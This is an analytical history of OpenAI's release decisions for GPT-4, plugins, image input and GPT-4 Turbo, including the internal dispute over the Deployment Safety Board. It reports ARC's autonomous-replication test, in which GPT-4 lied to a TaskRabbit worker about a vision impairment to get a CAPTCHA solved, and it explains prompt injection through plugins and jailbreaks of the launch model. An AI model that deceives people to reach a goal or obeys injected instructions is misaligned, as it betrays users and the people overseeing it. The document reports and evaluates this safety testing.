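Six months fits the calendar better than eight. OpenAI doesn't give the day in August when training ended, so the gap before release was between 195 and 225 days, or roughly six and a half to seven and a half months. Eight months fits only if OpenAI counted August and March as whole months or included its work on unfinished checkpoints. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, also gave a figure of about six months in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* (Kahn, 2023), published the day after the launch. The change made OpenAI's claim more modest, so it looks like an ordinary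 correction.

| Date | Event | Days before GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training and OpenAI starts recruiting outside testers | 195 to 225 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 104 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches the new Bing on an early GPT-4 | 35 |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI runs an internal adversarial test of the release version | 4 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 0 |

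ChatGPT launched about halfway through the period between GPT-4's training and its release. Part of the public could use an early version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still preparing the model for release. Bing users had one for the last 35 days, and some people in India had received results from one before that.

### What the outside experts tested

OpenAI eventually worked with more than 50 outside experts in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. These experts could judge answers that OpenAI's own staff could not. A machine learning researcher can tell that a model has offered advice about a toxic compound, but probably not whether the advice is right.

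Testers put a set of questions about weapons to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours and without any loss of accuracy. It concluded that the main risk was that the model could gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to someone without scientific training. Such a person would still have had difficulty, because the model's answers were often too vague to use and became less accurate when testers asked for instructions with many steps. The testers also couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances.

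In cybersecurity tests, GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that used them. It was good at drafting phishing emails once a tester had supplied background on the target.

One tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemistry database and a tool that checked whether a compound was for sale. Given a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found alternative compounds that the tester could buy. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home, and OpenAI couldn't establish why. Training the model to refuse dangerous questions helps only partly, because each step may look harmless on its own.

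OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers skewed the results. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and extensive higher education or industry experience. It also said that taking part did not mean endorsing its release plans. The people it thanked included Nathan Labenz, whom it had removed from the red team for talking to outsiders.

The experts used early versions of GPT-4 and precursors of the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI tested the release version on 10 March, four days before launch, after testing several similar versions. That left very little time to retrain and recheck the model, so a bad result would have forced OpenAI to either postpone the launch or release a model with a known fault. The company doesn't describe the results of that test or say what would have counted as failing it.

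### Testing whether GPT-4 could copy itself

The most unusual test came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under human control. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, which would make it hard to shut down. To do this, the model would have to set up copies of itself and acquire the resources to keep them running without human help.

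GPT-4 only produces text, so ARC connected it to a simple program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether this system, running on a rented cloud computer with a small amount of money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, make copies of itself and become harder to stop. ARC also tested whether the system could carry out particular tasks, such as phishing a named person, installing another language model on a new server and hiding traces of its own activity.

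In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason in writing, and the model wrote that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

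That exchange shows that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie during a task, but not that it could carry out all the steps replication requires. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of it.

OpenAI listed two serious limits on this result. ARC couldn't fine-tune the model, or train it further on the task in question. Someone who stole the model, or a customer whom OpenAI later allowed to fine-tune it, might get better results than ARC did. ARC also had no access to the final version, which could handle longer inputs and was in some cases better at solving problems. Both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions.

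OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement" about these capabilities in the released GPT-4, and described that work as a next step. By OpenAI's own account, it released GPT-4 without a reliable answer to the question it had asked ARC. The early result made disaster look unlikely, and going ahead may have been reasonable, but a review that could block the release until it had a reliable answer would have delayed it.

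### How OpenAI changed the model

The GPT-4 system card covers two versions of the model. OpenAI had trained the early version to follow instructions but had added few safety measures. It trained the launch version further to make it more helpful and less harmful. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version started listing possibilities, and the launch version refused.

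OpenAI did much of this work through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first trained GPT-4 to imitate good answers that people had written. It then used people's rankings of GPT-4's answers to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate a new answer. Finally, it trained GPT-4 to favour answers that the reward model scored highly.

OpenAI told its raters to favour refusals of certain requests, but the instructions didn't cover everything, and the resulting model could be reckless with some prompts and far too cautious with others. OpenAI therefore added what it calls rule-based reward models. Each of these was GPT-4 working as a classifier, using a written set of rules to sort answers into categories such as refusals in the desired style, evasive refusals, disallowed content and safe replies. The model being trained earned extra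 reward for refusing prompts that OpenAI knew to be harmful and for answering prompts that OpenAI knew to be safe.

OpenAI used its models to rewrite forbidden requests into very similar acceptable ones, to sharpen the boundary between the two. (As an invented example, a question about how to poison a dog could become one about which foods are poisonous to dogs.) OpenAI then used the classifiers to check that GPT-4 answered the acceptable versions. This was a sensible way to keep the model from refusing requests just because they contained alarming words.

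OpenAI also used GPT-4 to reduce the model's own fabrications. When a user gives a model a document and asks for a summary, the model may add claims that aren't in the document. OpenAI had GPT-4 answer such a prompt, list anything in the answer that it had made up, rewrite the answer without those parts and check again, up to five times. If the final check found nothing, OpenAI used the original and corrected answers as a pair to train the reward model. To reduce false claims about the world, OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong.

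The version of GPT-4 that testers first saw differed from the one OpenAI released, and OpenAI says it included prompts written by its red team in the training data. The testers' work therefore had at least some direct influence on the model's behaviour. The evidence that testing changed the product is much stronger for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT.

Even after these changes, the launch version could be jailbroken. OpenAI published several successful attempts, including one it called among the most effective ways to break the model at the time. The launch version would also write a program that calculated attractiveness from gender and race, which the Federation of American Scientists cited as a documented failure. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these examples, but they also show that it knew about the faults and didn't treat them as a reason to delay the release.

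### What the safety figures compare

The best-known safety figures for GPT-4 compare it with the older GPT-3.5, not with GPT-4 before its safety training. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it handled sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, in line with OpenAI's policies 29% more often.

The 82% reduction is relative to GPT-3.5's rate of answering disallowed requests. As hypothetical examples, if GPT-3.5 had answered 40 of every 100 such requests, GPT-4 would answer about seven, and if GPT-3.5 had answered only ten, GPT-4 would answer about two. OpenAI ran the comparison on prompts it had chosen for their difficulty, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary conversations.

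GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5, when completing sentences from a public collection of openings that tend to elicit such text from language models. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at not adding information to material a user had supplied.

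These are large improvements, but they don't measure what OpenAI gained by waiting. GPT-4 was a bigger model trained on more data, and Jakub Pachocki, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told Kahn that this seemed to explain part of its better accuracy. Some of the difference from GPT-3.5 would therefore already have existed in August.

A better comparison would give the early and launch versions of GPT-4 the same set of harmful prompts and count how often each complied. OpenAI built tests that could do this and used them to compare versions during training, but the card includes only selected examples of the two versions' answers. The closest figure to a before-and-after measurement is accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from models. OpenAI credits its work on fabrication with raising accuracy from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%.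 That is a good result for the months of work, though it measures accuracy, which paying customers want as much as safety researchers do.

### The forecasters' advice

OpenAI also tried to predict how releasing GPT-4 would affect its competitors. It feared that a race would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and speed up the development of more powerful systems. It recruited forecasters, whose expertise it judged by their record in competitive forecasting, and asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. OpenAI doesn't list the indicators, but an obvious one would be whether a rival brought forward its own release.

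The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. They were predicting the effects of each option, although people often describe this as advice. Waiting could slow the race and still not be worth the drawbacks. OpenAI doesn't give the size of either predicted effect, so the forecasters may have expected a large difference or a barely noticeable one.

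OpenAI did not wait another six months, which would have moved the release to mid-September 2023, and the system card doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that Bing already had an early GPT-4, which a delay to OpenAI's own launch wouldn't have removed. OpenAI was also losing money, and its staff may have thought that a safer and more accurate model than GPT-3.5 would do people some good. Any of these could be a decent argument, but OpenAI had just told readers that it considered a race dangerous and that a delay would help, so it owed them an explanation.

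OpenAI did respond to the prediction about publicity, writing that its recent deployments had shown the limits of a quiet launch when the new capabilities are novel and easy to use. It was surely thinking of ChatGPT. That experience shows that a quiet launch may fail to prevent a race, but not that a louder one does no extra harm.

In January, Altman played down the rumours about GPT-4 and predicted that people would be disappointed. But in March the company promoted the model's results on exams meant for humans, including a high score on a simulated bar exam, and several of its researchers gave Fortune interviews on launch day.

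OpenAI also kept the model's size, its training data and the number of chips it needed secret. This might have reduced acceleration risk by slowing down anyone trying to copy the model, but Sutskever told Kahn that the main reason was competition. "It is simply a competitive environment," he said, and he spoke of safety mostly as a reason for withholding such details about future, more capable models. This is a rare case from the period in which safety and business both supported a decision and an executive said which mattered more.

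Acceleration risk has another problem as a reason for the six-month wait. Holding back GPT-4 could calm competition only if OpenAI and Microsoft weren't intensifying it in other ways, but during those months OpenAI released ChatGPT and Microsoft launched the new Bing to challenge Google. If OpenAI held GPT-4 back partly to avoid a race, the race had already started by the time it released the model.

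### Whether the months made GPT-4 safe or saleable

OpenAI's card describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. Lowe told Kahn that OpenAI spent about six months, apparently the same period, fine-tuning the model to make it both safer and easier to use. The two accounts are compatible, since "iteration" can cover nearly anything, but they suggest different answers about whether OpenAI could have launched sooner. If OpenAI gave up half a year of sales for safety, the card is good evidence of its intentions, which is roughly how Toner later read it. If OpenAI needed the time to finish the product, the safety work may have cost it very little.

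A good deal of evidence supports the second reading. After pre-training, a language model continues text and often doesn't answer questions. Even OpenAI's expert testers found the base version of GPT-4 hard to use, and much of the later training improved it as a product. In a blind comparison using 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and the API, human raters preferred the launch version's answers to those of an ordinary GPT-3.5 model 70.2% of the time. They preferred them to those of the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had also trained with RLHF, 61.1% of the time.

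Customers also notice reliability before they notice most safety features. In its launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "can be subtle" in casual conversation. It promoted GPT-4 as more reliable, more creative and better at handling nuanced instructions on complex tasks. Reducing fabrication supported that pitch. Rewarding the model for answering harmless questions did too, because an assistant that refuses too much irritates paying customers.

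Some of GPT-4's training used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false, so it could not have happened before ChatGPT's release on 30 November. Kahn treated this as a commercial advantage, a "data flywheel" in which users of one product help to improve the next. Waiting to release GPT-4 gave OpenAI better data for making it accurate, which was a business reason to release ChatGPT first.

Still, ordinary product work is not an entirely convincing explanation for the gap. OpenAI had a usable model quite early, since Microsoft was already experimenting with it in the summer of 2022 and Labenz first received access as a prospective customer that August. OpenAI also moved faster with GPT-3.5. That series finished training in early 2022 and developers could use it by about the end of March, so the gap was probably no more than three months, and GPT-4 took at least twice as long. GPT-4 was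 a larger jump in capability and OpenAI may have needed longer to polish it, but more thorough safety work is an equally plausible explanation for some of the difference.

Safety work delayed GPT-4's release only if other work had to wait for it. Suppose that making the model pleasant to use took six months and that weapons experts tested it during five of them. Cancelling the expert testing would not have brought the launch forward. But if the engineers had a good product after five months and spent a sixth teaching it to refuse dangerous requests, the safety work delayed the launch by a month.

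OpenAI's description suggests that at least some of the work fell into the second category. The company ran several rounds of red teaming, adding safeguards after one round and testing again in the next. Engineers can't respond to a fault until someone finds it, and testers then have to wait for the safeguard to be built. OpenAI could do other work while it waited, but each extra round added a task to finish before launch.

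The last 35 days before release are the hardest to explain as product development, because Microsoft had by then decided that an early GPT-4 was good enough for the public. OpenAI reportedly thought Microsoft was moving too fast, which is consistent with a delay for safety, but also with the shortage of computers that was already limiting ChatGPT and that a new model would have made worse. OpenAI at first offered GPT-4 only to paying users, which reduced the number of users and brought in revenue. Brockman later described ChatGPT as a test of the infrastructure before GPT-4 arrived, which would also have given OpenAI a reason to schedule the stronger model well after the weaker one.

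OpenAI similarly held back GPT-4's ability to interpret images. At launch, the company offered it only through Be My Eyes, an app for people with impaired vision, and left it out of the system card. OpenAI may have limited the feature out of caution, since the published assessment didn't cover it, or because the company was short of computing power. Neither OpenAI's card nor Kahn's article gives a reason.

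Safety work probably delayed GPT-4's release, but by much less than six months. OpenAI did enough specialised testing and retraining to cause some delay, but the model needed months of fine-tuning anyway.

### A release decision without a threshold

OpenAI never said how safe GPT-4 had to be before it could launch. When Kahn raised GPT-4's limitations, Sutskever asked, "The model is flawed, ok, but how flawed?" He said OpenAI had judged its safeguards effective enough, and pointed to its rules against misuse and its monitoring of users. But the staff who handled abuse were overstretched, so the monitoring was a weaker safeguard than he made it sound. He also said the new model was better at avoiding fabrication and harder to jailbreak. As with ChatGPT, OpenAI took comfort from an improvement on its previous model.

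In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems, which provided an outside standard for this kind of decision. It groups the work into four functions. A developer should map the risks in the setting where people will use a system, measure them and manage them. The fourth function, govern, covers the organisation's culture and its arrangements for making sure that the other three happen.

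The Federation of American Scientists compared OpenAI's work on GPT-4 with the framework, but did not claim that OpenAI had followed it. The company mapped risks when it chose areas for its testers to investigate. It measured them mainly through red teaming, and also used automated tests for categories such as hate speech and advice on self-harm. Its methods for managing them included RLHF and filtering the training data.

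The Federation listed nothing under the govern function. It didn't accuse OpenAI of failing there, and the omission may only reflect what the card covers. But that function includes what matters most for a release date, such as who makes the decision and whether a reviewer can stop a launch. The card describes in detail how OpenAI tested GPT-4 but includes almost nothing about how it decided that the testing was finished. OpenAI's account of preparing GPT-4 for release doesn't mention the Deployment Safety Board, although Microsoft later told the UK government that the model had gone through the board's process.

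Following the NIST framework more closely might not have helped much, because OpenAI could have satisfied most of it and still launched whenever it liked. The framework recommends that developers regularly weigh the consequences of failure when deciding whether to go ahead, but it sets no threshold for what is acceptable. The Federation pointed out that this was deliberate, since NIST meant the framework to suit many kinds of system and left each developer to set its own tolerance for risk. It also doubted that anyone could properly describe the intended setting for GPT-4, which people could use for almost anything.

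Some of the testers thought the work fell short. ARC said that its testing so far was "insufficient for many reasons" and hoped that evaluations would become more rigorous as systems grew more capable. Aviv Ovadya, another member of the red team, concluded that "red teaming alone is not enough". He proposed violet teaming, in which companies would work out how a model might damage an institution or public good and then use the same model to build defences against that damage. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, proposed requiring companies to prove that a system would do no harm before releasing it. Hardly any general-purpose technology could pass that test, but a fixed requirement of some kind would at least have made it possible to say whether GPT-4 had met it.

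### What would show that the date moved

The simplest proof that safety work delayed the launch would be a plan from the autumn of 2022 with an earlier launch date, followed by a message moving the date because of something a tester or reviewer had found. A plan from August that already named March 2023 would be less conclusive, because OpenAI might have allowed extra months for safety from the start and so delayed the launch without ever postponing it. That plan would need to show how long OpenAI had set aside for each task.

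Even without a plan, dated test results for successive versions of GPT-4 would help show how much of the delay was safety work. OpenAI built its automatic tests partly to compare versions, so it probably has these results. If users' ratings stopped improving by January but refusals of dangerous requests kept improving until March, the later weeks were mostly safety work. If both kept improving until March, OpenAI could fairly say that it was making the model safer, but it would be hard to argue that it had a finished product and chose to wait.

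If the forecasters' report was written before OpenAI chose a March launch, it could have influenced the date, and the company's discussion of it might show that executives considered waiting until September and why they decided against it. If the report arrived in the final weeks, with the launch already arranged, OpenAI asked what a delay would achieve when it was unlikely to accept one.

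## New products from plugins to GPT-4 Turbo, March to November 2023

Nine days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to browse the web, run code and use other companies' software to order groceries. For the rest of 2023, it kept adding abilities and outside services to its existing models and gaining customers for them, but it did not release a successor to GPT-4.

| Date in 2023 | Release | Published safety document | Limited trial | Known delay |
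|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | ChatGPT Plus, the paid tier | None of its own | Waiting list in the United States | Short, for legal reasons |
| 1 March | ChatGPT API | None of its own | A few companies had early access | None |
| 23 March | Plugins, including web browsing | Safety sections in the launch post | Waiting list until May | Staged access, partly because of red-team findings |
| July | Code tool for all Plus subscribers | Safety section in the March plugins post | Waiting list from March | Staged access, as for plugins |
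| 28 August | ChatGPT Enterprise, for large companies | None of its own | A few early customers | None |
| 25 September | Image and voice input | System card for image input | Blind users from March, other testers later | Six months between demonstration and release |
| October | DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | System card | A small group of early users | None |
| 6 November | GPT-4 Turbo and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up themselves) | None of its own | API preview of the model | None for the model, but the shop for custom GPTs slipped to January 2024 |

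OpenAI wrote system cards for image input and DALL-E 3, which gave ChatGPT new kinds of input and output, but not for the products that mainly changed who could use a model or what they could connect it to. This is a little odd, because ChatGPT's own risks had changed mostly when a familiar model reached a new audience.

When OpenAI released the ChatGPT API in March 2023, it stopped requiring developers to have their applications reviewed before launch. It said better automated monitoring had made this possible. Unlike those reviews, monitoring can catch abuse only once people are using a product. OpenAI's abuse team was short of people and tools at the time, so this looks like a risky moment to rely more heavily on monitoring. But developers were signing up too quickly for OpenAI to review every application by hand.

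### The call for a six-month pause

An open letter dated 22 March 2023, the day before the plugins announcement, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, organised it. Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, signed it. The signatories wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories wouldn't quickly agree to one.

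Altman responded to the letter in April, in remarks to an audience at MIT (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, to which he replied, "We are not and won't for some time." He added that OpenAI had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it.

His answer about GPT-5 corrected a factual claim but committed OpenAI to very little. He gave no date before which training would not start, and OpenAI gave up nothing by holding off on training it wasn't yet planning to do. The six months were also a weaker example than he suggested, because OpenAI had needed much of that time to turn GPT-4 into a product.

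Altman's other complaint was more interesting. He said OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that had "all sorts of safety issues", and that the letter had ignored them. He was right about the letter, which concerned the training of more powerful models. OpenAI could have complied with it fully and still released nearly everything in the table. (GPT-4 Turbo is the doubtful case, since it would depend on what counts as more powerful.)

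Under OpenAI's arrangements, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviewed models that reached certain capability thresholds. Such thresholds could miss a product that gives an old model access to somebody's email account, because the model can then do new things without scoring higher on tests of the model alone. Microsoft's description of the DSB included "downstream deployment", which might have covered such a product. OpenAI's published account of how it prepared plugins doesn't mention the DSB.

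### Plugins and access to outside services

A language model by itself produces text, which a person has to act on. Plugins let ChatGPT send requests to other companies' software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) lists a dozen early partners, including the travel site Expedia, the grocery service Instacart and Zapier, which connects thousands of applications. OpenAI also ran two plugins itself, a web browser and a code tool.

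To make a plugin, a developer set up an API and wrote a short file describing what the API did and how to call it. At the start of a conversation, users chose which plugins to switch on. ChatGPT's software then added their descriptions to the model's input, and the model worked out from the conversation when to use one. If a user asked for a restaurant table on Friday, for example, the model could send a request to the OpenTable plugin and use the reply to write its answer.

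OpenAI's red team, which included outside testers, found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent or spam emails, get round the model's safety restrictions, or misuse information that users sent them. Plugins could also perform what OpenAI called "sophisticated prompt injection", an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to forward the user's latest emails. The model receives both the request and the page as text, and may follow the wrong instruction. An ordinary chatbot might then give a silly answer, but one with an email plugin could send the user's emails to a stranger.

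OpenAI gave its own two tools fairly strict limits. The browser could make only GET requests, which fetch pages, so it couldn't submit forms to buy something or post a comment. OpenAI wrote that this reduced some risks without eliminating them. Because a web address can itself contain information, an attacker could still try to make the model open one with the user's private details written into it. The browser also ran separately from the rest of OpenAI's systems and relied on Microsoft's Bing for search results and for filtering out harmful pages.

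The code tool could write and run programs in Python. OpenAI isolated those programs from its other computers and blocked them from the internet. These restrictions made the tool less useful, which OpenAI called "the right initial tradeoff".

The day after the announcement, the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) pointed out that these limits fit poorly with the Zapier partnership. OpenAI had cut the code tool off from the internet so that the model's code would have no direct effects in the world, and had then connected the same model to more than 50,000 actions in 5,000 applications. The policy was less inconsistent than this suggests. Code can do almost anything, so the only safe assumption is that some of it will do harm, while a plugin offers a fixed list of actions that its developer can restrict. But sending an email is an ordinary action for a plugin to offer, and OpenAI's own testers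 had shown how to use plugins for fraud.

One reader replied to davidad that the model was not an agent, had no goals and would never take over the world. That may be a reasonable response to fears of a takeover, but it does little to address prompt injection, in which the attacker supplies the goal.

#### What the staged release achieved

OpenAI first gave plugin access to a small number of developers and ChatGPT Plus subscribers from a waiting list. It said it was using the red team's findings both to restrict risky behaviour and "to inform our decision to gradually deploy access". The Decoder also reported that OpenAI gave the new security risks as its reason for going slowly. The evidence that testing affected the pace of release is stronger for plugins than for ChatGPT, because OpenAI stated the connection at the time and everyone on the waiting list could see that access was limited.

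OpenAI also had other reasons to go slowly. Its computers were already struggling to meet demand, early access for Plus subscribers helped to sell subscriptions, and a new platform needs developers before customers. The slow stage ended in May, only about seven weeks after the announcement, when OpenAI began offering browsing and plugins to all Plus subscribers. It didn't publish what it had learned in those weeks or what result would have led it to keep the waiting list.

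Low interest in plugins may have limited the harm more than the safeguards did. In June, Willison noted that Altman had recently been quoted as saying that plugins had not yet found product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them. Willison himself used browsing and the code tool every day but hadn't stuck with any outside developer's plugin. Attackers have little reason to target a feature that hardly anyone uses, so the limited harm during the trial is weak evidence that plugins were safe.

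#### The withdrawal of web browsing

On 3 July 2023, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browsing feature, one of the parts people used. Users had found that ChatGPT sometimes supplied the full text of an article when they gave it the address and asked, even if the article was behind a paywall. OpenAI said it wanted to treat content owners properly while it fixed the problem. It restored browsing in late September.

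OpenAI had considered publishers before the launch, promising in March that its browser would obey robots.txt, a file in which a website states which pages automated visitors may open. But robots.txt covers which pages a program may fetch, not how much of their text it may repeat to a user. A newspaper might let a search engine read an article so that readers can find it, and still expect them to pay to read it in full. Someone could have found the fault before launch by pasting in the address of a paywalled story.

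Still, iterative deployment worked here roughly as OpenAI said it should. Public use exposed a fault, and the company accepted a worse product for almost three months while it dealt with the problem. It could do so because browsing ran on its own servers. But the fault also threatened the revenue of publishers, who could sue, so OpenAI's quick response doesn't tell us how it would have handled a fault that mostly harmed ordinary users.

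### Image input, faces and the shortage of chips

OpenAI demonstrated image input with GPT-4 in March 2023 but did not add it to ChatGPT until late September. Until then, it offered the feature mainly to blind users of the Be My Eyes app. Two explanations for the wait emerged over the following months.

The safety explanation was mostly about faces. In July, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that OpenAI worried about the model recognising people in photographs. The model could identify some public figures, and OpenAI didn't want people to use it to identify strangers. Some places, such as Illinois, require companies to get consent before using people's facial data. The model could also make unwelcome or wrong guesses about someone's age or emotional state.

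The trial with blind users made this harder, because many of them wanted the app to describe faces. Some testers had valued being told who was smiling in a photograph, which a sighted person can see. The app stopped describing faces during the trial because of strict privacy rules, which took the feature away from the people who found it most useful and disappointed one user who spoke to Hill.

OpenAI described the trial in the system card it published with the September release. Nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people tested the app between March and early August, and by September the test group had grown to 16,000. More than a thousand other early users also tried image input. By the release, OpenAI had trained the model to refuse to identify people, and it refused 98% of the time in the company's tests. Reports from the summer show that OpenAI was still working on the problem months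 after the demonstration.

The other explanation was that OpenAI didn't have enough chips. In late May, Raza Habib, who ran the software company Humanloop, published notes of a discussion in which Altman also admitted that plugins lacked product-market fit. Habib later took the notes down. He wrote that a GPU shortage was delaying many of OpenAI's plans, and that the company couldn't offer image input to everyone until it had more GPUs. He also wrote that wider access for developers would come in 2024.

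OpenAI was short of computing power, and an executive explaining delays to customers has more reason to cite safety than a chip shortage, which sounds like poor planning. But image input reached ChatGPT in September and developers in November, both earlier than the notes had predicted. Either the chips arrived sooner than Altman expected or the shortage was less of an obstacle than he had suggested.

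A Microsoft release complicates both explanations. In July, Microsoft began to offer image input in Bing's chatbot, using GPT-4, and blurred people's faces before the images reached the model. Blurring was a crude fix that would have ruined the feature for many blind users, but the release shows that the problem with faces didn't by itself require a six-month wait, and that the two companies together had enough chips to serve some of the public. As with the first Bing chatbot, Microsoft released OpenAI's technology to the public before OpenAI did.

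In March, OpenAI lacked the chips to offer image input to everyone, and the model named people in photographs. Either problem alone could have delayed the release, so nobody can say how many months of the delay were due to safety. Of all the products in the table, though, image input has the best evidence that a limited trial changed what OpenAI eventually released.

### The dispute over reviewing GPT-4 Turbo

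OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023 at its first developer conference, in San Francisco. The model was faster and cheaper than GPT-4 and was trained on data up to April 2023. Its safety review became the subject of sworn testimony because Altman allegedly said the model didn't need one.

#### Murati's account

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said Altman told her that the legal department had decided the new model didn't have to go through the DSB. She found that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, gave a different account, and she sent the model through review anyway.

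Jurors in Musk v. Altman watched her recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth about the legal clearance, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré, who doesn't name the model. An earlier Wall Street Journal account, which Windows Central summarised, identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and reported that OpenAI's lead counsel had contradicted Altman.

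Murati has some reason to be critical, since she has left OpenAI and runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. But she doesn't seem to have been looking for a way to get rid of Altman. Khaleej Times reported her testimony that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and she also testified that her issues with him were "very much around management", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. Because she plays down her quarrel with him, her specific accusations against him are more believable.

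She could compare what Altman and Kwon each told her, but she couldn't know what they had said to each other. Altman may have made up the clearance. He may also have asked Kwon a narrower question, such as whether the agreement with Microsoft strictly required a review, and interpreted the answer the way he wanted. Misinterpreting the answer would be careless for a chief executive, but it wouldn't be a lie.

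#### What Sutskever knew

The dispute also appears in a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever sent to OpenAI's three independent directors before they dismissed Altman. One section is headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". When Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025, he said he had been "pretty careful" about the memo. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy then asked how he had checked that section.

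The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that Sutskever relied on Murati for this account. All the screenshots in the section came from her. "I got this information from Mira, and I believed it," he said. He hadn't spoken to Kwon about it and couldn't remember whether Kwon was general counsel at the time. He also didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had actually gone through the DSB. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, Sutskever said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," though he had thought he did at the time.

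He didn't withdraw the accusation. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He added that second-hand knowledge could be useful but should lead to further investigation.

Nearly everything published about the dispute traces back to Murati. The story appears in Sutskever's memo, Murati's testimony and Keach Hagey's reporting, but these are not independent sources. Sutskever's answers show that he got the story from Murati, and Futurism, summarising Hagey's book, traces the evidence to a screenshot that Murati shared with the board.

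The screenshot is better evidence than her memory. It shows a message on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, in which Altman apparently wrote that the lawyers saw no need for a review, so we can be fairly confident that he made the claim. We can be less sure what Kwon had told him, but Sutskever could have found out by asking Kwon.

#### The replies from Altman and OpenAI

Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility when he took the stand, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In his reported answers about his trustworthiness, Altman didn't explain the message about the legal department.

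OpenAI denied Musk's claims and argued that he sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his company xAI, Bloomberg Government reported. Musk did have an interest in undermining a competitor, but that does not affect whether Altman misdescribed a lawyer's advice in 2023, when Murati had no part in any lawsuit.

Eddy's questions to Sutskever suggest a more specific defence. She asked whether discussions with Altman had really disturbed Kwon, whether the model had gone through the DSB after all and whether Altman had opposed that. A lawyer's questions aren't evidence, but she probably wouldn't have asked the second one if she had expected an embarrassing answer. If the model did go through the DSB, OpenAI can fairly say that the public never received an unreviewed GPT-4 Turbo. That would also match Murati's account that she sent it there.

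The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati or whether he believed it.

#### A review that depended on one manager

It is strange that anyone at OpenAI treated this as a question for lawyers. The DSB's thresholds concerned what a model could do. Lawyers can interpret such thresholds, but they need testers to tell them whether a model has reached one. One could plausibly argue that GPT-4 Turbo hadn't, if it was only a cheaper way to run much the same model. OpenAI's marketing made this harder to argue. At the conference, the company presented GPT-4 Turbo as an improved and more powerful version of GPT-4, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Faster, Cheaper GPT-4 Turbo*.

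Toner had checked Altman's earlier claim about the GPT-4 features by asking for the DSB's paperwork. A false claim that a model is exempt from review is harder to catch than a false claim of approval, because an exempt model has no review paperwork to ask for. Someone has to doubt the claim and ask the person who supposedly granted the exemption.

Murati did that, and her position made it unusually easy. She led OpenAI's research, product and safety teams, according to O'Brien (2023), who interviewed her for the Associated Press. She could ask the company's top lawyer a question and insist on a review without anyone's permission. A much more junior product manager who received the same message from the chief executive would most likely have believed him.

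Her job also gave her a reason to let it go. As head of product she had a model to launch, and in early September OpenAI had announced the date of the conference, where developers were coming to San Francisco to see what was new. She was responsible both for meeting that date and for making sure that the review happened. By her account she chose the review, which is to her credit, but OpenAI had left that choice to her.

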